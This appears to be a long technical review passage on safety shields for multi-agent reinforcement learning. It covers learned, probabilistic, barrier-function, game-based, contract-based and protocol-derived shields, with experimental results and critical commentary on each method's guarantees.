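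The method avoids exponential growth when each agent's safety depends on only a few variables, however large the team is. If a local shield needs only k variables with m values each, n agents need n games of mᵏ states each. Platoons and supply chains fit this well because each agent interacts with a fixed set of neighbours.

On an open warehouse floor, any robot may meet any other, so a shield against all collisions needs every robot's position. Each local game would then have as many joint positions as the centralized game. Factored and dynamic shields avoid this by considering only nearby robots, but they need communication.

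The theorem also requires an order of assumptions, which may not exist even with only two agents. For example, suppose two forklifts meet in a narrow aisle, and each can give way only by backing into its own side bay. Forklift 1 can promise to give way only if forklift 2 keeps forklift 1's bay clear, and forklift 2 needs the same promise about its own bay. Whichever comes first in the order has no promise to rely on. Each forklift can keep the other's bay clear without help, so a designer could try to order four smaller promises instead, but the theorem doesn't cover this because it gives each agent a single rule and a single place in the order.

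The designer also has to find the local rules. Brorholt and colleagues call this an art, though they found natural choices in both case studies. A poor choice can't make the team unsafe as long as the local rules imply the team's rule, but it can leave some agent without a shield, forcing the designer to try again. Brorholt and colleagues suggest automating this search by trial and error, for instance with a genetic algorithm. An automated tool would have to find the guarantees and the agents' shields together, whereas in ordinary verification a tool can learn assumptions by testing them against finished components.

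## 2025 and 2026: learned and probabilistic shields for several agents

Nearly all the shields described so far depend on a handwritten model. In the abstract of a talk for ECOOP (2026), a programming conference, Könighofer calls the availability of an accurate model the central assumption of shielding. Accurate models are hard to write even for small environments, and Melcer and colleagues' first grid abstractions, for example, had bugs.

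Researchers have therefore tried replacing the exact safety game with other methods, such as training shields on observed violations, weighting actions by their probability of being safe, and using neural networks to keep continuous systems within safe limits. These methods suit environments that are hard to model, but they reduce violations without ruling them out. One 2026 study still uses the exact game, but to assess a system before anyone deploys an agent in it.

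### Learning a shield from collisions

Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2025), in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, present a method that learns one shield per agent using only feedback on whether a joint action caused a violation. The agents receive no model or safety rule. The shields need no messages at run time, but every agent must observe the full state.

For each agent i, a neural network gives every action a score Fᵢ(s, aᵢ) between 0 and 1, and the shield allows the actions that score above 0.5. To ensure that an agent always has an allowed action, the network divides each score by the highest one:

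Fᵢ(s, aᵢ) = g(zᵢ(s, aᵢ)) / max over a′ of g(zᵢ(s, a′))

Here zᵢ is the network's raw output and g is a function that makes it positive. The best action always scores 1. If an agent's three actions have values 2.0, 1.6 and 0.5 after g, their scores are 1, 0.8 and 0.25, so the shield allows the first two.

The shields must also make every combination of allowed actions safe. During training, the method therefore combines the individual scores into one score for the joint action:

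F(s, a) = max( D(s, a), minᵢ Fᵢ(s, aᵢ) )

The network D scores the joint action as a whole. The method trains F towards 1 for safe joint actions and 0.01 for unsafe ones. Because of the maximum, F is never lower than the lowest individual score. If F is low for an unsafe joint action, at least one agent's score must be low, and that agent's shield blocks its part of the joint action.

The corridor shows why D is necessary. With blue in cell 2 and orange in cell 4, the only unsafe joint action is (right, left). Without D, blue's "right" would need a high score because (right, stay) is safe, and orange's "left" would need one because (stay, left) is safe. The unsafe (right, left) would then score high too. With D, the network can give orange's "left" a low score, and D accounts for the safe joint actions this excludes. The result is a fixed right of way, as in the 2022 shields.

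But D could learn the whole safety rule by itself, leaving each agent with a single allowed action. A small penalty discourages this by lowering D wherever the individual scores already show that a joint action is safe.

Each agent's network has one output per action, so ten agents with five actions each need 50 scores in total, compared with 9.8 million if every joint action were scored separately. The method could therefore suit larger teams, but Melcer and colleagues tested it with only two agents.

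### What the learned shields guarantee

Melcer and colleagues prove that the shields are safe if the network has learned to keep F at or below 0.5 for every unsafe joint action in every state, because some agent's score is then also at or below 0.5. The scores don't have to be exact. But the training data cover only situations that the agents have encountered, and the method doesn't check the others, so nobody can verify from the data that the condition holds. The evidence that violations fall is empirical.

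The agents also have to commit violations to learn what counts as one. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) acknowledges the same limit for single agents whose shields use a learned model. *Safe Multi-Agent Learning via Shielding in Decentralized Environments* (2025), a doctoral abstract, claims to prevent all violations only when a model is available. Without one, it describes its aim as "maximizing safety".

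The method also assumes that every state has a safe joint action, which excludes many environments with momentum. In such an environment, the shield learns to block the action that sends a vehicle over a cliff, but not the earlier acceleration that made the fall unavoidable. Melcer and colleagues suggest also treating actions that lead to states with no safe joint action as unsafe, which would require another learned function to recognize those states.

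### Training the policy and the shield together

The learned shields are pre-posed, and Melcer and colleagues combine them with MAPPO. The shields keep changing while the policy learns, and this unexpectedly caused numerical errors. After long training, the policy sometimes made its most likely action about 10²⁰⁰ times as likely as the next one, and if the shield then blocked that action, the following update was too large to compute reliably. To prevent this, Melcer and colleagues stop the policy from making an action more likely once it is roughly 500 million times as likely as the least likely one. They also pull the preferences for blocked actions towards that of the least preferred allowed action.

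The experiments compared the method with unshielded MAPPO and with MAPPO plus a penalty for unsafe actions, using ten runs per setting. The tasks were navigation on the ISR grid map and two kitchen layouts from *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks prepare soup together. In all three settings, the shielded agents' violations per episode fell to zero by the end of training.

The effect on reward differed between tasks. On the grid, a collision ends the episode, and the agents at first learned to collide at once to avoid the small penalty for each time step. The shield blocked this shortcut, and the shielded agents earned the most reward. In the kitchens, shielded agents earned almost as much reward as unshielded agents, which were still colliding late in training. Agents with the extra penalty failed to learn a useful policy. Melcer and colleagues report these results as smoothed curves,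 without giving the total number of collisions or the final reward, so it is hard to say how many violations the shield prevented during training.

### Making unsafe actions less likely

Probabilistic logic shields keep a rule written by the designer but enforce it less strictly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) introduced them for single agents. The designer writes the rule in ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts can have probabilities. The program combines information about the current state with rules about danger and calculates P(safe | s, a), the probability that action a is safe in state s. The shield then changes the agent's policy π to

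π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) / P(safe | s)

where P(safe | s) is the average of P(safe | s, a) over the actions the policy might choose.

In the 2023 paper's driving example, accelerating behind another car is safe with probability 0.28. A conventional shield would block it, while the probabilistic shield only makes it less likely. Suppose the policy accelerates or brakes with equal probability, and braking is safe with probability 0.9. The policy then acts safely with probability 0.59, and the shield lowers the probability of accelerating from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.28 / 0.59, or about 0.24. This raises the probability of a safe action to 0.75.

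In *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 preprint that became a conference paper in 2025, Chatterji and Acar give each agent its own shield of this kind. They prove that the shielded team is at least as safe as the unshielded one, because the shields give more weight to safer actions and so can't lower the average probability of safety. They also state that the team becomes strictly safer whenever some agent's original policy violates its shield, but this is not always true. If all of an agent's actions are safe with probability 0.5, the shield leaves its policy unchanged.

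This guarantee is formal, but it only compares two policies, and Chatterji and Acar state that it doesn't ensure safety at each step. It also considers each agent separately, using that agent's own program. At the one-lane bridge, each vehicle's program would need a good estimate of whether the other vehicle is about to go, and the theorem doesn't provide one. The shields exchange no messages within a time step, so whoever writes the programs has to solve this problem.

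### Shields as norms

Chatterji and Acar use "safe" for any behaviour the designer wants, including cooperation. In their version of Stag-Hunt, two players each earn 5 if both hunt a stag, while hunting hares brings a smaller but reliable reward. Without shields, agents trained with PPO, a standard policy-learning algorithm, settled on hares and earned 1.99 per step. With a shield that forbids hunting hares, they earned 5.00. Another shield steered them towards an equilibrium in which each player hunts the stag 60 percent of the time. In evaluation, they hunted it 58 percent of the time and earned 2.63.

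In the Centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to continue or stop. Continuing increases the shared pot, but whoever stops gets slightly more than the other player. Shielded agents always played all 50 steps and earned 100.5, whereas unshielded PPO agents earned 42.8 on average, with a standard deviation of 35.8.

Some of these results follow almost directly from the rules. An agent that may not hunt hares has only one action left, so the score of 5.00 confirms that the designer chose a good equilibrium but says little about learning. The grid version of Stag-Hunt is more informative because the agents must also find the stags and reach them together. The table gives averages per episode for two agents, with the reward from evaluation:

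| Shield | Plants harvested | Stags caught | Penalties for hunting alone | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7 | 0.1 | 5.5 | 16.1 |
| Weak: cooperate when both agents are near a stag | 18.7 | 12.8 | 14.3 | 79.8 |
| Strong: cooperate wherever the agents are | 11.3 | 77.3 | 11.1 | 393.1 |

The strong shield increased the reward about 24-fold, but both shields at least doubled the number of penalties for hunting alone, because agents that try to cooperate sometimes arrive before their partner. A shield for a social norm can thus expose agents to more of the harm that the game penalizes.

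### When only some agents have a shield

The decentralized shields of 2022 and 2024 protect the team only if every agent uses one. Chatterji and Acar tested partial adoption in a public goods game, where each of five players can keep its money or put it into a pot, which the game multiplies by a varying factor and divides equally. They gave between zero and five players a shield that always made them contribute. When the average factor was between 1 and 5, so that contributing helped the group but cost the individual money, each additional shield increased cooperation and reward.

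The effect was strongest when all agents shared the same neural network. Training the shielded agents then also changed the policy of the unshielded ones. In the five-agent grid version of Stag-Hunt, two shields were enough for the team with fully shared networks to cooperate clearly more than the other teams.

Sharing a network can also spread a bad rule. With an average factor of 0.5, every contribution loses money for the group, yet the unshielded agents that shared a network with shielded ones contributed more and earned less. The shields influenced these agents through training but gave them no guarantee.

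These experiments used teams of at most five agents and five random seeds per setting. Computation grows only linearly with the number of agents, since each has its own program, but evaluating a single program requires much more computation as the number of states and actions grows.

### Barrier functions for continuous movement

A grid abstraction is awkward for robots that move continuously. Control barrier functions, which Xiao and colleagues used as a baseline in 2023, avoid the grid. A barrier function h assigns each state a number that is positive if the state is safe and negative if it is unsafe. In discrete time, the controller must satisfy

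h(sₜ₊₁) − h(sₜ) + α·h(sₜ) ≥ 0

with α between 0 and 1. If h is 1 now and α is 0.1, h must be at least 0.9 in the next step. It can approach zero but never fall below it, so an agent that starts in a safe state stays safe. Unlike solving a safety game, this requires someone to find a suitable h first.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions*, learn the barrier function h with a graph neural network. The network represents agents as nodes and their local interactions as links, so it can handle different numbers of agents. They first train a MAPPO policy for the task without safety constraints and freeze it. The graph network then adds a correction to each of the policy's actions. This correction should be close to zero in safe situations and steer the agent away from danger otherwise.

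The network learns the correction by imitating a safe action that an optimization program computes for each sampled state. Training also rewards the network for separating safe from unsafe states and penalizes violations of the inequality above. At run time, the agents use only the network, which is faster than solving the optimization problem at each step.

Deng and colleagues tested this on a version of *simple spread*, in which agents must cover landmarks without coming too close to each other or to the edge. They compared it with plain MAPPO, MAPPO plus an adaptive penalty, and MACPO, which limits the expected cost of violations.

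| Method | Violation rate | Landmarks covered |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 31.2% | 84.8% |
| MAPPO with adaptive penalty | 8.4% | 80.9% |
| MACPO | 2.3% | 72.7% |
| Barrier function network | 3.3% | 82.9% |

The network prevented about nine tenths of the violations with little loss in task performance. But the abstract's claim that the method "consistently achieves zero-violation safety constraints" contradicts the measured violation rate of 3.3 percent. The claim relies on barrier function theory, which requires the inequality to hold at every step. Training only penalizes breaches of it on average over sampled states, so the evidence for safety is empirical. The paper also confusingly equates the violation rate with the share of landmarks left uncovered, which would be 17.1 percent.

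The three-page paper doesn't specify how far each agent can sense, what it knows about its neighbours, or how many agents took part, so readers can't tell how much communication the method needs or compare its largest team with the twelve agents of Xiao and colleagues. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that frequent corrections can make agents overcautious or leave them stuck in narrow passages.

### Solving the game to assess a network

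In *Shielded Analysis*, Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026) keep the exact safety game but use it mainly to decide whether a system can be defended at all, with the shield as evidence for the answer. They argue that most work on shielding treats the winning region as an intermediate step towards the shield. A safe defence exists exactly when the initial state lies in the winning region. Training a defender cannot prove that a system is indefensible, because a better defender might still exist.

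Their example is a computer network with five hosts. An attacker and a defender take turns. The attacker can spread to neighbouring hosts or destroy hosts it has compromised, and the defender can monitor, isolate and repair them. The defender must keep at least three hosts in operation and ensure that the database and its backup are never compromised or destroyed at the same time. The attacker may try to destroy hosts at most twice.

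Before computing the winning region, Hsain and Almuhammadi remove the attacker moves that would break this limit. If breaking the limit counted as a violation, the attacker could win by breaking it.

The game has 150,000 positions, of which 100,000 already violate the rule. The defender can stay safe from 23,730 of the others, including the initial one. Hsain and Almuhammadi also trained an attacker and a defender against each other within this winning region and measured the average share of hosts that stayed clean. They repeated the analysis for four variants:

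| Network | Winning positions | Defender actions the shield allows | Clean hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23,730 | 71.8% | 53.9% |
| More links between hosts | 23,310 | 70.7% | 22.7% |
| Unlimited destruction | 20,526 | 46.3% | 47.5% |
| Only two hosts must stay in operation | 33,966 | 81.8% | 77.9% |
| One forgotten shortcut removed | 23,858 | 73.3% | 80.7% |

All five networks are defensible. Removing the shortcut that lets the attacker bypass the web server increased the share of clean hosts from 54 to 81 percent but barely changed the winning region. Adding links reduced the share of clean hosts. The links determine how quickly the attacker spreads but not which actions the defender can take, so they affect how well the network can be defended more than whether it can be defended.

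These experiments support measuring both safety and performance, but they are weak evidence that the verdict is more useful than the shield. The verdict was positive for all five networks and for 90 more that Hsain and Almuhammadi generated at random, so it did not separate good designs from bad ones. The clean-host figures did separate them, but those figures come from learned policies, which may not be the best for either side.

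The verdict is a formal guarantee only if the model is correct and deterministic, the players take turns, and both observe everything. The game has one defender and one attacker, so there is no team to coordinate without communication. The number of positions grows as quickly as in other joint games. Ten hosts instead of five, with the same rules, would give about 469 million.

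## 2026: local shields from jointly certified promises

A local shield can allow more actions if its agent may rely on what the other agents' shields guarantee. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, an agent may rely only on agents that come before it in a fixed order, because promises that depend on each other in a circle can all fail together. Contract-based compositional shielding, a method from 2026, removes this order. The designer chooses a contract, which is a tuple containing one promise per agent. The designer then checks all the promises at once in a single safety game and derives one shield per agent from the result. While the agents learn, the algorithm compares several contracts and favours those that give the team the most reward.

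Yang and Yoshida used a different approach in the same year, in which a designer writes a safe protocol for the whole team. A program then turns it into one shield per agent, even if the agents observe different things.

### Two agents with two actions

A small example motivates the use of contracts. Two agents each choose action 0 or 1. Only the joint action (1, 1) is unsafe, and the team earns the most with (1, 0). Suppose each shield must keep the team safe whatever the other agent does. Then neither agent may ever play 1, because the other might play 1 in the same step. Only (0, 0) remains, so the team can't earn the best reward.

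If agent 2 promises always to play 0 and its shield enforces this, agent 1 may play either action, and (1, 0) becomes available.

The splitting algorithm that Melcer and colleagues published in 2022 also leaves more than (0, 0). If it starts from (0, 0) and considers agent 1 first, it adds action 1 for agent 1, because (1, 0) is safe. It then rejects action 1 for agent 2, because (1, 1) would become possible. The other starting points and orders work out as follows:

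| How the designer builds the shields | Allowed joint actions | Best one included? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe against every action of the other agent | (0, 0) | no |
| Agent 2 promises to play 0 | (0, 0), (1, 0) | yes |
| Agent 1 promises to play 0 | (0, 0), (0, 1) | no |
| Splitting from (0, 0), agent 1 first | (0, 0), (1, 0) | yes |
| Splitting from (0, 0), agent 2 first | (0, 0), (0, 1) | no |
| Splitting from (1, 0), either order | (0, 0), (1, 0) | yes |
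| Splitting from (0, 1), either order | (0, 0), (0, 1) | no |

The 2022 algorithm always keeps two joint actions, the most any Cartesian set can contain here. It may not keep the best one, because it chooses arbitrarily and ignores the reward. The example is therefore a problem only for shields that must hold against every teammate action, not for every earlier method. It doesn't require circular promises either, since agent 1 relies on agent 2 but not the reverse. A fixed order with agent 2 first would also recover (1, 0). In this case, contracts add a way to use the reward to decide which agent gives way.

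### One game for all the promises

Each promise φᵢ is a safety rule in LTL about the facts in agent i's label, which may include facts about other agents. Labels describe states, so a promise about actions, such as "agent 2 always plays 0", can be expressed only if the state records the last action.

A safety automaton with states Qᵢ tracks each promise. If S is the set of joint states in the environment model, the game has the states

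X = S × Q₁ × … × Qₙ

For a game state x and a joint action a, Post(x, a) is the set of all game states that can follow. The designer solves the game by repeated deletion, as for a centralized shield, but now asks for a whole Cartesian set of safe joint actions in each state:

W₀ = X

Wₖ₊₁ = { x : no promise is broken in x, and there is a non-empty Cartesian set R of legal joint actions such that Post(x, a) lies in Wₖ for every a in R }

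The states that remain form the rectangular winning region. The name comes from the fact that a Cartesian set for two agents forms a rectangle in the table of joint actions, once its rows and columns are in a suitable order. A contract counts as certified if it meets two conditions:

1. The promises together imply the team's safety rule.
2. The initial game state lies in the rectangular winning region.

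For every state in the region, the designer then fixes one such Cartesian set, and agent i's shield allows agent i's part of it. Several sets may qualify, and all of them are equally safe. The method picks the one with the most individual actions in total, breaking ties first by the most joint actions and then by a fixed order.

The rectangular winning region contains the same states as the ordinary winning region for the same promises. A single joint action is already a Cartesian set, so a state stays in the region whenever one joint action leads back into it. Requiring Cartesian sets therefore rules out joint actions but no states, and a contract passes the second condition exactly when a centralized shield exists for its combined promises.

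### Why the circle does no harm

The soundness theorem states that a team whose agents choose only actions allowed by their shields stays in the rectangular winning region, keeps every promise, and therefore follows the shared rule. The proof is an induction over time steps:

1. The first game state is in the region, by the second condition.
2. If the current state is in the region, the agents' independent choices form a joint action from the fixed Cartesian set. Every state that can follow is in the region, because this was the test for including the set.
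3. No promise is broken in any state of the region, so every promise holds throughout the run. By the first condition, so does the shared rule.

At the one-lane bridge, two shields that each relied on the other allowed a crash because each model left out the joint action (go, go). The joint game includes this action. If both vehicles promise never to be on the bridge together, any Cartesian set with "go" for both contains (go, go), which leads to a broken promise, so the deletion step rejects the set. The agents can rely on each other's promises because the designer has already tested all combinations of their allowed actions. The same test would cover the two forklifts that each need the other to keep a side bay clear, where no ordering of the agents works.

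The proof is short because the joint game already establishes most of what it needs. Contract-based shielding lets agents make promises in any direction, but it requires this joint game instead of the small local games of the 2024 method.

### What each agent must be able to work out

An agent can use its shield only if it knows which actions the shield currently allows, and these depend on the joint state and on every promise automaton. The method therefore assumes that each agent can compute its own allowed actions from the name of the active contract and its own history of observations. The agent doesn't need to know which actions the others are allowed to take. Agents that observe the full state can always compute their allowed actions, because they can run all the automata themselves.

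Agents with limited vision may be unable to apply their shields. Certification tests only the two conditions above, so a contract can pass even if some agent can't tell apart two states in which its shield allows different actions. The designer then has to add information to that agent's observations. The 2024 satisfiability encoding of Melcer and colleagues avoids this problem by making each shield a function of the agent's observations from the start, but it sometimes finds no shield.

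All agents must also use the same contract. Suppose, in the two-action example, agent 1 follows the contract in which agent 2 always plays 0, while agent 2 has already switched to the one in which agent 1 always plays 0. Each may now play 1, so (1, 1) can occur. The method therefore switches contracts only between episodes. A second theorem shows that no episode then breaks the rule, provided it starts in a state that the new contract's certification covers. Switching mid-episode could leave the team in a state from which the new promises can no longer hold.

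To change contracts, the agents have to agree on the new one and may have to exchange their average rewards. They communicate only between blocks of episodes, and not at all after training, when the contract no longer changes.

### Searching for promises

Before training, a program combines candidate promises into contracts, tests each contract, and stores those that pass in a library, so the designer doesn't have to write them by hand. The program considers only formulas at most one operator deep, and tries promises of the form "always p" before those of the form "p at the next step". Each agent may have at most two promises at once.

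Even so, the program can test only a small fraction of the possibilities. If each of two agents may take one or two promises from a list of 1,024, there are about 275 billion contracts. The search tested at most 12,001 of them. It reached its preset limit in five of the six environments and ran out of candidates first in the warehouse environment.

Much of the design work is also in defining the facts that the promises can mention. The environments' labels include "train 1 yields to train 2", "robot i doesn't block the queue" and "the holder hasn't left its plate before the goal". Someone who defines these has already described most of a protocol, and the search finds which parts work together.

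### Choosing a contract by its reward

During training, the algorithm treats the library as a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which one repeatedly picks among options with unknown payoffs. It trains the agents under one contract for a block of 5 or 10 episodes and scores the contract by the average return per agent and episode. After every block it multiplies all earlier counts and totals by 0.95, because the agents keep improving and old scores become a poor guide. Once it has tried every contract, it picks the one with the highest value of

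μ + β · √( log(1 + max{1, N_total}) / N )

where μ is the contract's discounted average score, N its discounted number of blocks, N_total the sum of these numbers over the library, and β the weight on exploration.

Suppose contract A has an average of 4.0 with N = 2, contract B has 3.6 with N = 0.5, and β is 1. The second term is about 0.79 for A and 1.58 for B, so the algorithm picks B. The discount shrinks N for contracts the algorithm has not used recently, so it returns to them from time to time.

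The developers set β to 1 in five environments and to 0 in the foraging environment, where rewards are rare and they wanted to avoid going back to poor contracts. With β = 0, a contract may be tried for only one block of five episodes. A contract that earns rewards only after the agents have learned to coordinate could score badly in that block and never be tried again. The developers prove that every choice from the library is safe, but do not claim that the selection converges to the best contract.

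By a third theorem, on optimality, if some contract in the library allows a best safe policy, then the best policy available in the library is as good as the best safe policy overall. This follows because every policy that a certified contract allows is safe, so none can beat the best safe policy, and by assumption a best safe policy is itself available.

The theorem's usefulness depends mostly on whether its assumption holds. In the two-action example, a library with only the promise "agent 1 always plays 0" excludes (1, 0), and learning cannot recover it. According to the paper, the assumption holds if the labels distinguish the best policy's actions and the library contains a contract that allows exactly the best joint action in every state the team can reach. Including such a contract amounts to writing the optimal policy into the promises, so someone would have to know that policy or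 find it by search. The theorem also covers only policies that depend only on the current state, so if the best safe behaviour depends on earlier events, the state has to record them.

### Why a stricter contract can earn more

The developers point out that a more permissive shield isn't always better for the team. For example, in their foraging environment, two level-1 agents have to collect one level-2 food item on a 5 by 5 field, which works only if both stand next to it and choose "load" in the same step. The rule forbids failed attempts to load.

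Each agent has six actions. When both stand next to the food, 26 of the 36 joint actions are safe: the 25 in which neither agent loads, and the one in which both do. The largest safe Cartesian set consists of those 25, so a shield that keeps as many joint actions as possible would prevent the agents from ever collecting the food. The only safe Cartesian set that includes loading contains just the joint action in which both load. The agents would select this set by promising to load whenever both are in place.

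This also affects the 2022 splitting algorithm. If it starts from any of the 25 joint actions without loading, it ends with all 25 and no way to load. If it starts from the one in which both agents load, it can't add any others. An arbitrary start would usually keep the agents safe but rule out the reward.

### Six environments and fifteen algorithms

The evaluation covered six cooperative environments. In Pressure Plate, two agents stand on plates to hold doors open while a runner crosses to the goal. Robots deliver shelves in a warehouse in RWARE, agents draw paths to their targets on a grid in Connector, and two trains run on a single-track railway in Flatland. The other two environments are the foraging task and a car platoon based on the 2024 environment. The default tasks use three agents in Pressure Plate and two in RWARE, Flatland, foraging and the platoon.

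| Environment | Shared rule | Ordinary per-agent shields for this rule? | Contracts examined | Certified | Certified and stricter than the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | gaps stay within limits | yes | 12,001 | 22 | 1 |
| Connector | reserved routes stay clear | no | 4,097 | 81 | 1 |
| Flatland | no train gets stuck in a deadlock | yes | 4,097 | 337 | 2 |
| Foraging | no failed attempts to load | yes | 4,097 | 390 | 1 |
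| Pressure Plate | the runner always has a way back | no | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| RWARE | no empty robot blocks a loaded one in the queue | no | 1,369 | 16 | 0 |

An ordinary per-agent shield here must hold against every action of the other agents. In three environments, no such shields exist for the default rule. In Pressure Plate, the runner can't keep a door open if a holder walks away. In Connector, an agent can't force another off its reserved route. In the warehouse queue, the blocking robot and the loaded robot sometimes have to choose matching actions in the same step.

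The shields that failed here are of the strictest kind, as in the two-action example. All three rules have certified contracts, so a centralized shield exists for each. If the agents share a common label, the 2022 method could split that shield and would find at least one safe joint action per state. The evaluation does not include shields from the 2022 or 2024 splitting methods, which would have been the closest competitors.

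Of the 15 algorithms, eight have no shields, five have ordinary shields and two have contracts. The unshielded algorithms include independent learners, learners with centralized training, and three that train with a limit of zero violations. The contract versions build on IPPO and IQL, which train each agent separately. Shielded-Joint-PPO, a shielded controller that chooses the team's joint action, gives a rough estimate of how much reward is possible.

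Where ordinary shields exist, contracts reportedly earned more reward than those shields and approached the reward of the shielded joint controller. Each setting had three runs of a million steps, and the rewards are shown as smoothed learning curves with 95 percent confidence bands but no table of final returns, so the exact size of the gain is hard to state.

In Pressure Plate, the baselines with ordinary shields used a substitute rule that keeps the runner out of both doors and everything behind them. The runner then can't reach the goal, so contracts that let it through would earn more almost by definition. In the contract, each holder promises not to leave its plate before the goal is reached, and the runner promises to keep a way back. The search was limited to one candidate besides the default, so this environment tests whether a good contract works, not whether the program can find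 one.

A certified contract must imply the shared rule, so one that isn't stricter is equivalent to it. Equivalent contracts have the same winning states and, with a fixed way of breaking ties, should give the same shields. If the last column of the table counts the whole library, the bandit had at most three different shields to choose from in any environment, even though the library held up to 390 contracts. In the warehouse it had only one, so the gain over ordinary shields there came from solving the joint game, not from extra promises or from learning which contract works best.

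### The joint game remains

Certification still runs over the joint states of the whole team, multiplied by the states of every promise automaton. Pressure Plate has at most 28 cells, so three agents have up to 21,952 joint positions and 125 joint actions, or about 2.7 million position-action combinations before counting doors and promises. Six agents on the same grid would have about 7.5 trillion. The program may have to solve a game over this joint space for every contract whose promises imply the rule.

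The platoon is much smaller than the one that local games handled in 2024, with two controlled cars instead of nine, gaps below 20 instead of 200, and speeds only between 0 and 2.

Training is no slower with contracts. In the four environments that had runs with both methods, IPPO with contracts took 0.73 to 1.04 hours per run, and training with ordinary shields took 0.77 to 1.06. These times exclude building the library, which takes exponentially longer as the team grows. The paper's future work includes searching for good contracts without enumerating them. That would reduce the number of games, but each game would still cover the joint state space.

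### Local shields from a written protocol

Contract-based shielding assumes that each agent can work out its allowed actions, while Yang and Yoshida construct shields that do this from partial observations. Their setting is the Dec-POMDP without communication. The designer supplies a model of the possible moves and observations, together with a protocol in a small formal language, a process algebra. A protocol P is built from these parts:

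- Sh.P: the next joint state must lie in the set Sh, and the protocol then continues as P.
- A guarded choice: continue as P₁ if the current state lies in a set g, and otherwise as P₂.
- μX.P: run P, and start again wherever X appears.
- *idle* and *fail*: end successfully or unsuccessfully.

The simplest useful protocol is μX.(Safe.X), which means "always move to a safe state". A protocol can also prescribe a sequence of joint states, which is how the two blind agents in the paper's example reach their targets.

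A program then produces the shields in three steps. It translates the protocol into an automaton, then builds a global machine whose state consists of the set of joint states the environment might be in and the current position in the protocol. Finally, for each transition, it collects the joint actions that lead to the prescribed states from every one of these joint states, and picks the largest Cartesian subset.

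In the third step, each agent i gets a local machine that tracks which states of the global machine are consistent with everything the agent has observed. At each time step, the local machine allows the actions that the global machine's output includes for agent i in every one of these states. If no action qualifies, it reports a shield failure.

The agent's set of candidates always includes the global machine's true state, so the intersection argument from the 2024 method also applies, with candidates that depend on the whole history.

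This guarantee has two gaps. If an agent's candidates include *fail* along with other states, the local machine ignores *fail*, so nothing protects the team if the protocol really has failed. The other gap is in the second step, which collects actions that can lead to a prescribed state. Such an action always does so when moves are deterministic, as in the paper's path-finding tests, but when moves are random it might also lead somewhere unsafe, and the definition, read literally, would still admit it.

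Yang and Yoshida check each shielded model with PRISM, a program that computes the lowest and highest probability of an event over all policies the agents might follow. For the blind agents, the probabilities of a shield failure and of an unsafe state are both zero under every policy. This is a guarantee only for the model checked. The paper states no general safety theorem, so the check has to be repeated for every new map or protocol.

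The sets can become very large. Two agents on a map with seven free cells have 42 joint positions in which they don't share a cell, and these positions have about 4.4 trillion subsets. A local machine tracks sets of global states that contain such subsets. Only the sets that can occur matter, but the method has no bound on their number.

### Path-finding with a random policy

The experiments use small grids on which agents must reach their targets. Agents collide only if they are in the same cell, so two agents may swap places, unlike in the grid tests of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues. The agents first chose uniformly at random from their allowed actions.

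The conservative protocol, μX.(Safe.X), gives the global machine no way to distinguish situations. A joint action therefore survives only if it is safe in all the positions the agents might be in, and often each agent may only stay where it is. The permissive protocol has a separate branch for every combination of observations, so a joint action has to be safe in far fewer positions. The table gives percentages of runs. No shielded run had a collision.

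| Grid and agents | Visible distance | No shield: collided / reached targets | Conservative: reached | Permissive: failed / reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4, two agents | 2 | 72.7 / 27.3 | 5.1 | 0 / 92.9 |
| 4 by 4, two agents | 1 | 72.7 / 27.3 | 5.5 | 0 / 90.6 |
| 4 by 4, two agents | 0 | 72.7 / 27.3 | 4.6 | 32.5 / 29.5 |
| 3 by 3, three agents | 1 | 98.6 / 1.5 | 1.7 | 36.3 / 29.2 |
| 4 by 4, three agents | 2 | 96.9 / 3.1 | 0.9 | 2.2 / 53.3 |
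| 4 by 4, three agents | 1 | 96.9 / 3.1 | 0.6 | 41.4 / 25.6 |

With two agents that can see at least one cell, the permissive shield more than tripled the share of successful runs. This is partly because an unshielded run succeeds if it avoids a collision long enough, but random movement usually causes one first. With three agents and a view of one cell, the shield ran out of safe actions more often than the team succeeded. Such runs count as failures, not collisions, so the zero-collision figure doesn't cover what the agents would do once no safe action remains.

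On the 4 by 4 grid with three agents, fewer teams reached their targets with the conservative shield than without a shield. Yang and Yoshida suggest using the satisfiability method from 2024 instead of choosing the largest Cartesian set. This might reduce failures by choosing sets that are compatible across states.

### Learning under the two protocols

In a second test, two agents that could see one cell used Q-learning on a 3 by 3 grid. Without a shield, collisions became rarer during training but didn't disappear. Penalizing collisions reduced them faster, but slightly fewer teams reached their targets. All shielded agents avoided collisions throughout.

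Agents reached their targets most often when they learned under the permissive shield, or learned without a shield and received the permissive one afterwards. Agents under the conservative shield did little better than random movement, because they had almost no choices to learn from. No shield failures occurred in this setting, so the test does not show how well agents learn when a shield runs out of actions, which is the main weakness in the larger random tests.
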